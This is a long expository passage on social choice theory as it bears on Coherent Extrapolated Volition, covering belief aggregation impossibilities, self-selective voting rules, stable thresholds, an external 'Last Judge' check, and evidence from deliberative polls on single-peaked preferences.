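People may disagree about what an action will lead to. Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum of utilities doesn't cover such disagreements, because it concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. It applies to a coin toss, but not to a decision about a new technology that some people think is safe and others think is dangerous.

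In 1954, Savage extended expected utility theory to decisions in which the probabilities are not given. He described an action as a prospect, which assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If someone's preferences among prospects satisfy his axioms, there is a utility function and exactly one set of probabilities such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Two people can both satisfy the axioms and have very different probabilities.

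### Why the weighted sum breaks down

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group of such people could itself decide by maximising expected utility. They imposed three conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities.
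- If all members have the same probabilities, the group has them too.
- The group never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another.

They proved that the group must then take its probabilities from a dictator. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached similar conclusions for a single profile, so the problem remains even if the AI combines people's wishes only once. The group has a dictator under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, and no solution exists under strong Pareto.

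Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, sketch the reason for two people and two states. Suppose that Ana, Ben and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, and the group also satisfies strong Pareto. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's, with positive weights *a* for Ana and *b* for Ben. If the outcome in state *s* is *x*, that state contributes

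*a* *p*ᴬ(*s*) *u*ᴬ(*x*) + *b* *p*ᴮ(*s*) *u*ᴮ(*x*)

to the sum, where *p*ᴬ(*s*) and *p*ᴮ(*s*) are the probabilities that Ana and Ben give to the state. But the group has its own probability for the state and its own utility for *x*, and their product must equal this contribution, apart from a constant. The group's utility function must therefore combine Ana's and Ben's utilities in the ratio *a* *p*ᴬ(*s*) to *b* *p*ᴮ(*s*).

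Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that the technology is safe, Ben thinks there is a 20% chance, and their weights are equal. Ana's utilities must then count four times as much as Ben's in the state where it is safe, and a quarter as much in the state where it isn't. The group has only one utility function, so it can't use both ratios. The ratio is the same in every state only if Ana and Ben have the same probabilities.

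This argument assumes that Ana's and Ben's wishes differ but are not exact opposites. If they have the same utility function, the group can adopt it and average their probabilities. Mongin found that in larger groups, other solutions may exist when some members' utilities or probabilities are combinations of those of other members.

Giving up expected utility theory doesn't help much either. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility persists under a much weaker condition, that the group prefers one prospect to another whenever the first has a better outcome in every state. An AI that violated this condition would sometimes choose an option it knew to be worse whatever happened. The Pareto condition is a more promising place to look for a mistake.

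### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example of a unanimous preference that a group has little reason to adopt. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, which one of them will win and the other will not survive. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0, and losing −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10,

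which is more than 0, so both want the duel. Yet one of them will get 1 and the other −5. If their utilities are on a common scale, the duel leaves them with a total of −4, whoever wins.

The duellists want opposite results, and they agree to fight only because they also hold contradictory beliefs. Mongin called this spurious unanimity, which he defined as unanimity without unanimous reasons (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, 2015, written in 1997). He assumed that the people involved were ideally reflective and could defend their preferences. Making each duellist more rational on his own would not necessarily solve the problem, because each already reasons correctly from his own probabilities.

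But an agreement based on conflicting beliefs is not always a bad one. Mongin and Pivato describe two people who compare a risky prospect with a guaranteed utility of 0. In one state, the first person gets 20 and the second gets −10, and in the other state the payoffs are reversed. Each person thinks the state that favours them has a 60% chance, so each expects 8. This is spurious unanimity too, but if they both assigned each state a probability of 50%, each would still expect 5. Both would accept the prospect at any shared probability between one third and two thirds.

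*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that separates the two cases. A unanimous preference counts only if at least one set of probabilities, shared by everyone, would justify it for each person. The duel fails because each man wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above five-sixths, and both men's chances can't be that high. The test doesn't require a common scale for people's utilities, so it could be added even to a strict unanimity rule.

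Mongin went further and argued that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain about anything. That standard seems too strict for the coherence step. If Ana wants a park for its birds and Ben wants it for football, neither reason casts doubt on the other. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler make a similar point about trade, which most people accept when it results from differences in taste, because tastes cannot be wrong.

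### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Because of the duel example, Gilboa and colleagues restricted Pareto indifference to prospects where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They proved that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because these prospects are in effect ordinary lotteries. The condition also affects beliefs. Suppose everyone gives some event a 50% chance. Everyone is then indifferent between getting *x* if the event happens and *y* if it doesn't, and getting *y* if it happens and *x* if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a 50% chance. The rest of the proof plots each event as a point whose coordinates are people's probabilities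 for it, much as the proof of Harsanyi's theorem plotted lotteries.

In the duel, the restricted condition does not apply because the men disagree about who will win. A group that gave their beliefs equal weight would put the first man's chance of winning at 50% and calculate an expected utility of −2 for each man. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so an AI could trust experts more on matters of fact without giving their wishes more weight.

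People can also agree on a probability because each of them lacks what the other knows. The following story is adapted from a three-state example by Mongin and Pivato. A child is lost in one of three valleys, with a probability of 49% for the northern valley, 2% for the middle one and 49% for the southern one. Ana has searched the southern valley and Ben the northern one, without finding the child. Ana now assigns a probability of 96% to the north, and Ben assigns the same probability to the south. If a rescue team can search either the two outer valleys or the middle one, Ana and Ben agree that searching the outer valleys has a 96% chance of success. The restricted Pareto condition therefore applies and favours that plan. But their combined knowledge implies that the child is in the middle valley.

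Averaging their probabilities also gives the wrong answer, with 48% for each outer valley and 4% for the middle. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) proposes combining utilities by a weighted sum but probabilities by a geometric average, which multiplies them. He shows that, given minimal Pareto and continuity conditions, only such rules let a group both maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs in the standard way as evidence comes in. Ana gives the south a probability of 0 and Ben gives the north 0, so the geometric average leaves only the middle valley. But anyone who gives the truth a probability of 0 also rules it out for the whole group, which is a serious risk with eight billion people.

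Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that how to combine people's utilities is an ethical problem and what the group should believe is a problem about evidence, so the two should be settled separately. They therefore look for a Pareto condition that does not constrain the group's beliefs. They use an idea that Henri Poincaré applied to roulette. People may disagree about how hard the croupier will spin the wheel, but a tiny difference in force changes the slot where the ball lands, so almost whatever they believe about the force, they will give red and black nearly the same probability. Pivato and Tchouante consider sequences of gambles that depend on ever finer details, for which everyone's probabilities approach the same values. Their condition requires that the group not end up with a preference opposite to the one all its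 members share on such a sequence.

This condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with no negative weights. It places no restriction on the group's probabilities. It also avoids the problem of the lost child, because ordinary private information does not change the probabilities that the sequence approaches. For instance, learning how hard the croupier tends to spin barely affects the chances of red and black.

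The result suits an AI that knows more than the people it serves, because the AI could use its own probabilities with a weighted sum of their utilities. It would override a unanimous preference only if at least one person would not hold that preference given the AI's probabilities. This condition is met in the duel and in the search for the child, where Ana and Ben want the same thing but are both wrong about where to look. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not determine the weights.

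### Weights that follow successful predictions

The AI researcher Andrew Critch took the opposite course in 2017 and kept the ordinary Pareto condition. He considered two parties with different beliefs who together build a machine to act for both of them. They want a policy that neither could improve on, by their own beliefs, without making it worse for the other by the other's beliefs. Critch proved that the machine must then judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must change the weights as it makes observations:

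new weight ∝ original weight × probability the party gave to the observations.

If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and the technology turns out to be safe, Ana's weight becomes four times Ben's. The same ratios caused the contradiction in Mongin's theorem. Critch avoids the contradiction by letting the machine's utility function depend on what happens. If ten independent forecasts of this kind all turn out in Ana's favor, her weight becomes more than a million times Ben's.

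Both parties accept this in advance because each expects to predict better than the other. In effect, they bet their influence on their forecasts. The machine would also let the duellists fight, since each man, given his own beliefs, prefers to fight.

Critch's rule makes sense for parties who could otherwise refuse to build the machine. It is less suitable for CEV, where Ben would lose almost all his say over the future because he had been wrong about facts. The people best able to predict the AI's observations would probably include its programmers, and Yudkowsky wanted them to have no extra say.

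### What happens to agreement when people know more

CEV combines what people would want if they "knew more", so extrapolation might remove differences in belief before the coherence step begins. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argued that these differences are therefore hardly relevant. The AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone, and the Pareto condition could refer to what people would want if they also knew those probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem would then apply again.

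That would remove the contradiction, but it could also remove agreement. The duel shows how much depends on what people learn:

| What the two men believe | First man expects | Second man expects | Who wants the duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 85% sure he will win | 0.10 | 0.10 | Both |
| Each has an even chance | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| The first man will certainly win | 1 | −5 | The first man |

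As the men learn more, they first switch from agreeing to fight to agreeing not to, and then they stop agreeing. Losing the first agreement is good because it rested on error. But the second agreement was sensible, and it rested on uncertainty that the men shared. Insurance also depends on shared uncertainty. People pay into a common fund because nobody knows whose house will burn down, and if everyone knew, the owners of the other houses would have no selfish reason to pay. An AI that extrapolated people until they knew their own fates could find less agreement than one that stopped earlier.

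The designers would therefore have to specify how much the extrapolated people know. If the AI varied how far it extrapolates until wishes cohered, as Yudkowsky suggested, it might not extrapolate the duellists at all, because they already agree to fight. The no-betting test would guard against this mistake. Another safeguard would be to consider only extrapolations in which people know what the AI knows about general facts but not who will gain or lose. People would then still have a reason to insure one another, but the AI would need to distinguish the two kinds of information.

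### Whether beliefs would converge

Giving people the same information might not give them the same beliefs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the best-known result on this question in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence, and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

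The proof uses the set of all states compatible with what is common knowledge. The different things Ana might have learned divide this set into parts. Her probability for the event is common knowledge, so it must have the same value, *q*, in every part. The event's prior probability given the whole set is an average over the parts, so it is also *q*. By the same reasoning, it equals Ben's probability, so Ana and Ben must agree.

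The search for the child shows how conversation can help even when people seem to agree. Suppose Ben knows that Ana has searched the southern valley. If she had found the child there, she would be certain that the child was in an outer valley. When she gives that a probability of only 96%, Ben can infer that her search failed. He already knows that the child isn't in the north, so only the middle valley remains. People who had "grown up farther together" would have many opportunities for such inferences.

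All this depends on the common prior. In reply to the comment about the AI's better estimates, someone pointed out that the answer probably depends on what priors really are and whether people share them, but granted that the theorems might not matter for such an AI. Suppose Ana starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of some claim and Ben with odds of 100 to 1 against it. Both then see evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is true. Ana's odds rise to 10,000 to 1, while Ben now thinks the claim is as likely as not. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they could still disagree about what the AI should do.

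More evidence would eventually bring Ana and Ben to agree if the question were one that evidence could settle, such as whether a drug works. Many questions that matter for CEV are harder to test, such as how a kind of society that has never existed would develop over a thousand years. In 2006, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect more agreement. If Ana came to see her prior as an accident of genes and upbringing, no more likely than Ben's to be accurate, she could not consistently keep preferring it. Extrapolated people would presumably know a lot about where their priors came from, but they might disagree about that too.

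The AI could avoid the issue by replacing everyone's probabilities with its own. This is harmless when Fred asks for the wrong box, because the diamond is in the other one. But another commenter objected that it makes little sense to call a probability accurate outside special cases such as dice, where symmetry fixes the chances. If the evidence is compatible with both Ana's conclusion and Ben's, the AI's probabilities depend on its prior, which its programmers chose. If they gave it Ana's prior, the extrapolated Ben would be almost certain of a claim that the real Ben, after seeing all the same evidence, would have given no more than a 50% chance.

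## 2000 to 2004: letting people choose the rule that combines their wishes

The designers of CEV have to choose thresholds, scales and starting probabilities before they know what anyone's extrapolated volition is. Yudkowsky thought these choices only had to be good enough for a first round, because the extrapolated volitions could then replace them, a step he called renormalisation.

### How the procedure replaces itself

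In renormalisation, the AI asks what people would want it to be. The question can be as narrow as how they would want their volitions extrapolated, or as broad as a request to write "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". The answer could be an improved version of the first procedure, a legislature, a constitution, or something that doesn't extrapolate anyone's volition. If people would rather the AI not act on their extrapolated volitions at all, it replaces itself with something else they want or shuts down.

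Yudkowsky used this to answer many objections. If chimpanzees ought to count, the majority can give them citizenship in the next round. If some moral argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolated people will accept it and write it into the next procedure. If it would be best to grant each person's wish separately, people can vote for that.

He did not want to start with separate wishes, because no individual could then change the rules that govern how individuals affect one another. If the programmers got those rules wrong, the mistake would be permanent. Individuals could agree to pool their wishes later, but the agreement would not cover anyone who refused or infants who could not understand it.

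A collective procedure can also be hard to replace. Suppose the first procedure requires 95% agreement for everything, and 90% of people would prefer a threshold of 60%. They cannot lower it, because lowering it also requires 95% agreement. This is why Yudkowsky wanted to require compromise over rules but not over meta-rules, the rules for changing rules.

### The regress of rules

Choosing a rule for combining people's wishes also requires combining their wishes, so that choice needs its own rule, and so does the choice of that second rule. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this difficulty in 1962. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barberà and Jackson credit them with raising it first but complain that they avoided it and concentrated on unanimous consent.

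Yudkowsky accepted that someone has to provide the first rule: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He thought that different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same final procedure, or that each might lead to a different one that would select itself. In the second case, he was content with any of these procedures as long as the result was a good place to live.

Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example of the second case, with nineteen people and four outcomes:

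| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* |
| 4 | *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* |
| 5 | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* |
| 6 | *d*, *b*, *a*, *c* |

Four familiar voting rules choose four different winners:

- The Borda count, which gives an outcome three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, chooses *a*.
- Condorcet's rule, which picks the outcome that beats every other by majority, chooses *b*.
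- A runoff between the two outcomes with the most first places chooses *c*.
- Plurality voting, which only counts first places, chooses *d*.

If people care only about results, they rank the four rules exactly as they rank the four outcomes. Each rule, including the Borda count and plurality, therefore selects itself when people use it to vote on the rules. Another round of voting changes nothing, so whoever picked the first rule has in effect picked the outcome.

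A shorter list of rules can change this. Thirteen of the nineteen people prefer *c* to *d*, so if only plurality and the runoff are available, plurality replaces itself with the runoff. So the result depends on which rules the AI considers and where it starts.

### Rules that always select themselves

The economist Semih Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked whether any rule would select itself whatever people wanted and whatever the rivals were. He called such a rule universally self-selective. If two rules lead to the same outcome, people are indifferent between them, and it is enough that the rule selects itself under some way of breaking these ties. His theorem assumes the following:

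- The rule chooses a single outcome for every profile of rankings without ties, however many outcomes there are.
- The rule is neutral, which here means that it does not favour any outcome because of its name.
- If everyone ranks the same outcome first, the rule chooses it.
- People know one another's preferences and rank rules only by their results.

When there are at least three outcomes, the only universally self-selective rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships.

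The running example shows why majority voting fails. Suppose a rule decides between any two options by majority, and chooses *y* from *x*, *y* and *z*. Ana and Chloe both prefer *x* to *y*, and the AI would choose *x* if Ana were dictator, so Ana's dictatorship would beat the rule by two votes to one. If the rule chooses *x* instead, it loses to Chloe's dictatorship, and if it chooses *z*, it loses to Ben's.

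The general proof connects universal self-selectivity to Arrow's theorem. Suppose a universally self-selective rule chooses *x* from *x*, *y* and *z*, and must choose between itself and a rival that would pick *z*. People rank the two rules as they rank *x* and *z*. The rule selects itself, so by neutrality it must also choose *x* when only *x* and *z* are available. By the same reasoning, removing losing outcomes never changes the winner.

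We can now say that the group prefers one outcome to another if the rule chooses it from the two. These preferences cannot form a cycle, because the outcome the rule chose from the three in the cycle would lose to one of the others once we removed the third. They respect unanimity, and they satisfy Arrow's independence condition because we give the rule only the two outcomes in question. By Arrow's theorem there is a dictator, whose favourite the rule always chooses.

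Héctor Hermida-Rivera proves in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) that the result is the same if a rule competes with only one rival at a time. Koray and Slinko exclude rivals that choose an outcome when everyone would prefer another. Besides dictatorships, this allows rules that choose the outcome a particular person likes least, among those that can't be improved for anyone without harming someone else. These rules still single out one person, so they don't suit a design in which everyone counts equally. Hermida-Rivera also proves that if some outcome beats every other by majority, Condorcet's rule selects itself, and is the only neutral rule that does so while respecting unanimity and treating people alike. If extrapolation removed majority cycles, the dictatorship would no longer be necessary.

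Koray's theorem does not apply to a sum of utilities, because it covers only rules that use rankings. If the scale is fixed, no rival rule can choose an outcome with a higher total, so the sum always selects itself. In the running example, it does so whether we leave Ana's numbers alone, so that *y* wins, or double them, so that *x* wins. Every set of weights selects itself in this way, so renormalisation cannot correct a bad set if people judge rules only by their results.

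Yudkowsky did not need the initial dynamic to select itself, since he expected people to replace it. The theorem matters for the final replacement, which only has to satisfy the people who actually exist. The four rules in the example of the nineteen people show that this is possible without a dictator. But the designers cannot guarantee, before they know the profile, that a fair rule based on rankings will survive every challenge.

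### Thresholds that a society would keep

Barberà and Jackson set an easier test. They call a voting rule self-stable if people using it would not vote to replace it. They consider a group that repeatedly votes on whether to change the status quo, where a change needs at least *s* votes to pass. People don't yet know which changes they will support, but each person has a known probability of supporting any change. People prefer thresholds that make them more likely to get their way. A threshold *s* is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than *s* people prefer it to *s*.

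In one example, six reformers each have a 99% chance of supporting a change, and four conservatives each have a 1% chance. The reformers' ideal threshold is four votes. If exactly three people support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, and any given reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. With four supporters, the chance is about two thirds. Each reformer therefore wants a change to pass with four votes but not with three. For similar reasons, the conservatives' ideal threshold is eight votes.

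| Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Everyone prefers 4 |
| 4 | The four conservatives have enough votes to raise it |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers have enough votes to lower it |
| 7 or 8 | Neither group has enough votes to change it |
| Above 8 | Everyone prefers 8 |

A simple majority, which is 6 votes out of 10, is therefore not self-stable. If the reformers used it to lower the threshold to 4, the conservatives could then raise it to 8, and the reformers could not lower it again. The reformers could avoid this by thinking ahead, but the example shows that a rule can last even when most people want to change it, because they don't have enough votes. Barberà and Jackson say they are not judging which constitutions are better.

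Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another example, three of five people each have a 50% chance of supporting a change, and the other two have chances of 37.5% and 18.75%. The first three want a threshold of 2, and the other two want 3 and 4, respectively. When the threshold is 3, the three people who want 2 can lower it, and when it is 2, the other two can raise it to 3.

Barberà and Jackson solve this problem by letting the group use a separate threshold for amendments. There is then always a self-stable combination, such as majority voting on ordinary questions and unanimity for changing the voting rule. In the example of the reformers and conservatives, requiring seven votes for amendments would be enough to protect majority voting.

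Yudkowsky wanted the reverse, with compromise over rules and easier changes to meta-rules. California once had such an arrangement. School bond measures needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with only 53.4% in favour. Barberà and Jackson call the old arrangement "inherently unstable". Instability is acceptable in a first procedure that people are supposed to replace, but it weakens any protection that depends on a high threshold. If 10% of humanity can block an action but a majority can abolish that power, the 10% are protected only as long as the majority keeps the rule.

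### How people judge procedures

Both results assume that people judge rules by the outcomes they expect. Nicolas Houy instead considered people who value rules for their own sake, such as voters who would object to a dictatorship even if it benefited them. Koray and Slinko call this an important point but add that people cannot completely ignore outcomes. In the vote between majority rule and Ana's dictatorship, Chloe might vote for majority rule because she dislikes dictators more than she prefers *x* to *y*, and majority rule would then win by two votes to one.

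Extrapolated people with "settled philosophy" would probably care about procedures in this way. That removes the assumption behind Koray's theorem, but a libertarian and a democrat may both care deeply about procedures and still want different ones. If people can rank procedures in any order, the AI again has to combine conflicting rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to procedures just as it does to other options.

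People may also agree about a rule while disagreeing about everything it will decide. Barberà and Jackson show that if everyone is equally likely to support a change, everyone's preferred rule is majority voting, even if that likelihood is only 1%, because each person is more likely to be on the larger side than on the smaller one. This agreement depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Once they know, supporters of a change will favour any threshold that lets it pass, and opponents will favour any that stops it. Extrapolation might therefore destroy agreement about procedures, as it might about insurance, by giving people too much knowledge of their own positions.

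The results also assume a fixed list of available rules. Barberà and Jackson consider only thresholds, and an AI that could offer lotteries, vetoes or separate territories might find something more widely acceptable. But one possible answer to Yudkowsky's broadest question, what code humanity wants to run, is a program that simply brings about *x*. If the list includes such programs, every outcome has a rival rule that selects it, as Koray's proof requires, and choosing the code amounts to choosing the outcome. The programmers could prevent this by restricting the list, but that would give them more influence over the result.

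### The 80% and the Last Judge

Both models assume a fixed group, whereas renormalisation can change whose wishes count. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people turn out to care about being nice. The other 80% would not vote for anything that harmed themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since none of the voters would suffer. They might also rewrite the procedure to include only themselves.

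This would be a one-way step, because the excluded 20% could not vote themselves back in. Starting with a collective procedure therefore postpones such steps but doesn't rule them out. More exclusions could follow. If each remaining group also split 80 to 20, four exclusions would leave about 41% of the original population with all the power.

Yudkowsky refused to forbid this outcome in advance. A special rule would complicate the initial dynamic, could contain mistakes, and might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He also thought that programmers who adjusted the procedure until they liked the result would be taking the decision away from humanity. He told Rovner that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". He expected people to add a bill of rights to the next procedure. It might bind every later procedure, which would also be irreversible, but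 people would have chosen it themselves.

The only safeguard Yudkowsky would accept was an outside check. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI started. The judge could stop the AI but not alter its plans.

He was not sure that even this was wise, because a good future might horrify someone from the present. He thought that if Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake. A Last Judge with similar blind spots could reject an outcome that later generations would be grateful for.

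An off switch also lets the programmers steer the future if they can try again after each refusal. Yudkowsky calculated that choosing among three designs would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

The protection is even weaker for the 20%, because the judge has to compare the AI's whole plan with what would happen if the AI never started. If the alternative is that someone else's badly designed AI kills everyone, even a judge appalled by the treatment of the 20% may have good reason to approve the plan.

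## 2003 onward: whether informed discussion makes wishes agree

Majority cycles cause much of the trouble described so far. They make supermajority thresholds unreliable, and they are partly why a fair voting rule may not survive a vote on the rules themselves. But a cycle can arise only if people rank the outcomes in sufficiently different ways, and extrapolation may make their rankings more orderly. Theorists call such an assumption a domain restriction, because the aggregation rule then has to handle only some of the possible profiles.

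### Wishes along a line

The best-known restriction is Black's, which requires that the outcomes can be arranged on a single line so that each person's liking falls as you move away from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If nobody is indifferent between outcomes, preferences are single-peaked on a line exactly when, of any three outcomes, nobody ranks the middle one last. Ana, Ben and Chloe fail this test whichever outcome we put in the middle, because Ana ranks *z* last, Ben ranks *x* last and Chloe ranks *y* last.

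Single-peaked preferences exclude majority cycles. Suppose the outcomes are different speeds of technological change, the number of people is odd, and we order the people by their favourite speed. The person in the middle, the median, prefers their own favourite to any faster speed, and so does everyone whose favourite is the same or slower, so together they form a majority. The same argument applies to slower speeds, so the median favourite beats every alternative. If we remove it, preferences over the remaining speeds are still single-peaked, so one of those speeds beats all the others. Repeating this gives a complete ranking.

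A rule that chooses the median favourite also gives people no reason to lie, as Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. Someone who wants slower change than the median gains nothing by asking for even slower change, because the median stays where it is. Asking for faster change can only move the result away from what they want. Gibbard's theorem does not apply because it assumes that people may have any ranking.

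The same pattern would help an AI that uses a supermajority threshold, though this is an inference rather than something the literature on CEV discusses. If simple majorities cannot form a cycle, larger ones cannot either. Nor can a series of permitted steps lead to a change that the threshold forbids. Suppose the AI moves from *z* to *y* and then to *x*, each time with 95% support:

- If *y* lies in the middle, everyone who prefers *x* to *y* also prefers *y* to *z*, so at least 95% prefer *x* to *z*.
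- If *x* lies in the middle, everyone who prefers *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*, with the same result.
- Outcome *z* cannot lie in the middle, because everyone who prefers *x* to *y* would then prefer *z* to *y*, and the first step would have failed.

With a 95% threshold, the AI would reject a speed of change only if at least 95% of people favoured a faster speed, or at least 95% favoured a slower one. It would rule out the two extremes and leave the choice among the remaining speeds to people. That is close to what Yudkowsky described, and it does not require people to agree on the best speed.

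### More than one dimension

The futures an AI might choose between differ along many dimensions. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, cite a 1967 result by Charles Plott. When options differ along several dimensions, a majority winner is certain to exist only if people's preferences are symmetric around a central point, which is very unlikely in a large electorate.

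Suppose the favourite points of Ana, Ben and Chloe are the three corners of a triangle, and each person prefers points nearer to their own. Take any point that is not on the line through Ana's and Ben's corners. Moving it straight towards that line brings it nearer to both of them, so a majority supports the move. The same is true for the other two pairs of people. No point lies on all three lines, so for every point there is another that a majority prefers. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that the resulting cycle of majority preferences can extend over the entire set of options, which potentially gives great power to whoever decides the order of the votes. The 64% rule works in any number of dimensions, but only if people's favourites do not form separate clusters.

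The designers could take the median on each dimension separately, but this can override a unanimous preference. Suppose there are three possible projects. Ana wants only the first, Ben only the second and Chloe only the third, and each prefers plans closer to their own ideal. For each project, two of the three people want it left unbuilt, so the AI builds nothing. That plan is a distance of 1 from each person's ideal. Building every project at a third of full size would reduce the distance to about 0.82, so all three would prefer it.

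### Agreeing about the question

Dryzek and List (2003) argued in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* that social choice theory is compatible with deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should reach decisions by exchanging reasons and not only by counting votes. Many political theorists had thought the two conflicted, but Dryzek and List argued that discussion can help create the conditions under which voting produces meaningful results.

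This claim is more modest than one Jon Elster described in 1986, that rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous, leaving nothing to aggregate. In 2002, Christian List distinguished substantive agreement, in which people want the same thing, from meta-agreement, in which they see the choice in terms of the same dimension, even if they want different things.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) explains how meta-agreement could produce single-peaked preferences. Suppose people discuss how to generate electricity. They first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn where the options lie on that scale, with coal cheap but dirty, natural gas cleaner but more expensive, and wind cleaner and more expensive still. Finally, each person picks a favourite and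 ranks the others by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about the environment puts wind first and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost does the opposite.

Under CEV, people who had "grown up farther together" might come to describe their disagreements in the same terms, and a voting rule could then rank the options. But the coherence step also requires an option to have wide support, and meta-agreement does not imply that any option does.

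### What happened in nine deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with data from Deliberative Polls. In these polls, researchers interview a random sample of the public, invite them to a weekend of discussion, and send the participants balanced briefing material beforehand. During the weekend, participants talk in small groups and question panels of experts and policymakers. Moderators avoid steering the groups towards any option or towards consensus. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

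The data covered thirteen issues from nine polls. Six were about electricity in Texas, one was about whether Australia should become a republic, and one was about the British monarchy. The ninth took place in New Haven, Connecticut, and covered the local airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns.

The researchers measured closeness to single-peakedness by finding the line that fits the most people's rankings. If that line fits the rankings of 80 out of 100 participants, the closeness is 0.8. Even completely disordered rankings would score above zero, because some line always fits some of them. If there are no ties, the minimum is about 0.67 for three options, 0.33 for four and 0.13 for five.

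Across the thirteen issues, closeness increased by 0.10 on average. The effect depended on how much public attention the issue had received beforehand and on how much the participants knew at the end:

| Prior public attention | Issues | All participants | More informed | Less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate | 3 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High | 3 | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

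The last two columns cover only the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge. The largest overall increase was in New Haven, where closeness on revenue sharing rose from 0.52 to 0.80. The options there ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they already had a natural order.

Jonathan Aldred had suggested in 2004 that participants might simply adopt positions that political leaders had prepared for them. The larger increases among better-informed people count against this explanation, although people who learn more may also differ in other ways. An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion itself matters. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with revenue sharing. In both groups, the increase for revenue sharing came mainly while the group was discussing it.

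The range of subjects is narrow, however. Nine of the ten issues with low or moderate public attention concerned electricity in Texas. On the seven that had received the least attention, average closeness was still only 0.63 after the discussions, so on average more than a third of the participants did not fit even the best line. On all thirteen issues, some option already beat or tied with every other before the weekend began, so although the discussions made preferences more orderly, they did not have to resolve a cycle that left any group without a winner.

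The discussions did not generally bring people closer to wanting the same thing. The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell from about 41% to 37%, averaged over the issues. Among those who named a first choice in one of the Texas polls, support for energy conservation fell from 72% to 35% over the weekend, while support for new coal plants rose from 7% to 31%. Yet closeness to single-peakedness rose from 0.37 to 0.50. An AI that required 70% agreement would have promoted conservation before the discussion but not after it, although the later opinions were better informed and easier to arrange on a line.

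### Simulated discussion

Computer simulations suggest that the effect of discussion depends on how people respond to one another. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference aggregation* (2007), simulated people repeatedly adjusted their rankings to those of others with similar rankings. This made a consistent majority ranking markedly more likely only if they considered a wide enough range of people. The increase was larger when there were more options, but fewer different rankings survived. Because these people conformed without exchanging reasons, a consistent majority ranking does not prove that anyone has learned anything.

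Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated discussion among people who could also be indifferent between options. Discussion tended to bring their preferences closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties for first place. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them, whether or not people had reached meta-agreement.

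Combining discussion with voting also has theoretical limits. In *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023) prove an impossibility theorem about voting rules meant to be consistent with deliberation. They conclude that relaxing an axiom can avoid the impossibility, but that each way of doing so compromises a core democratic value.

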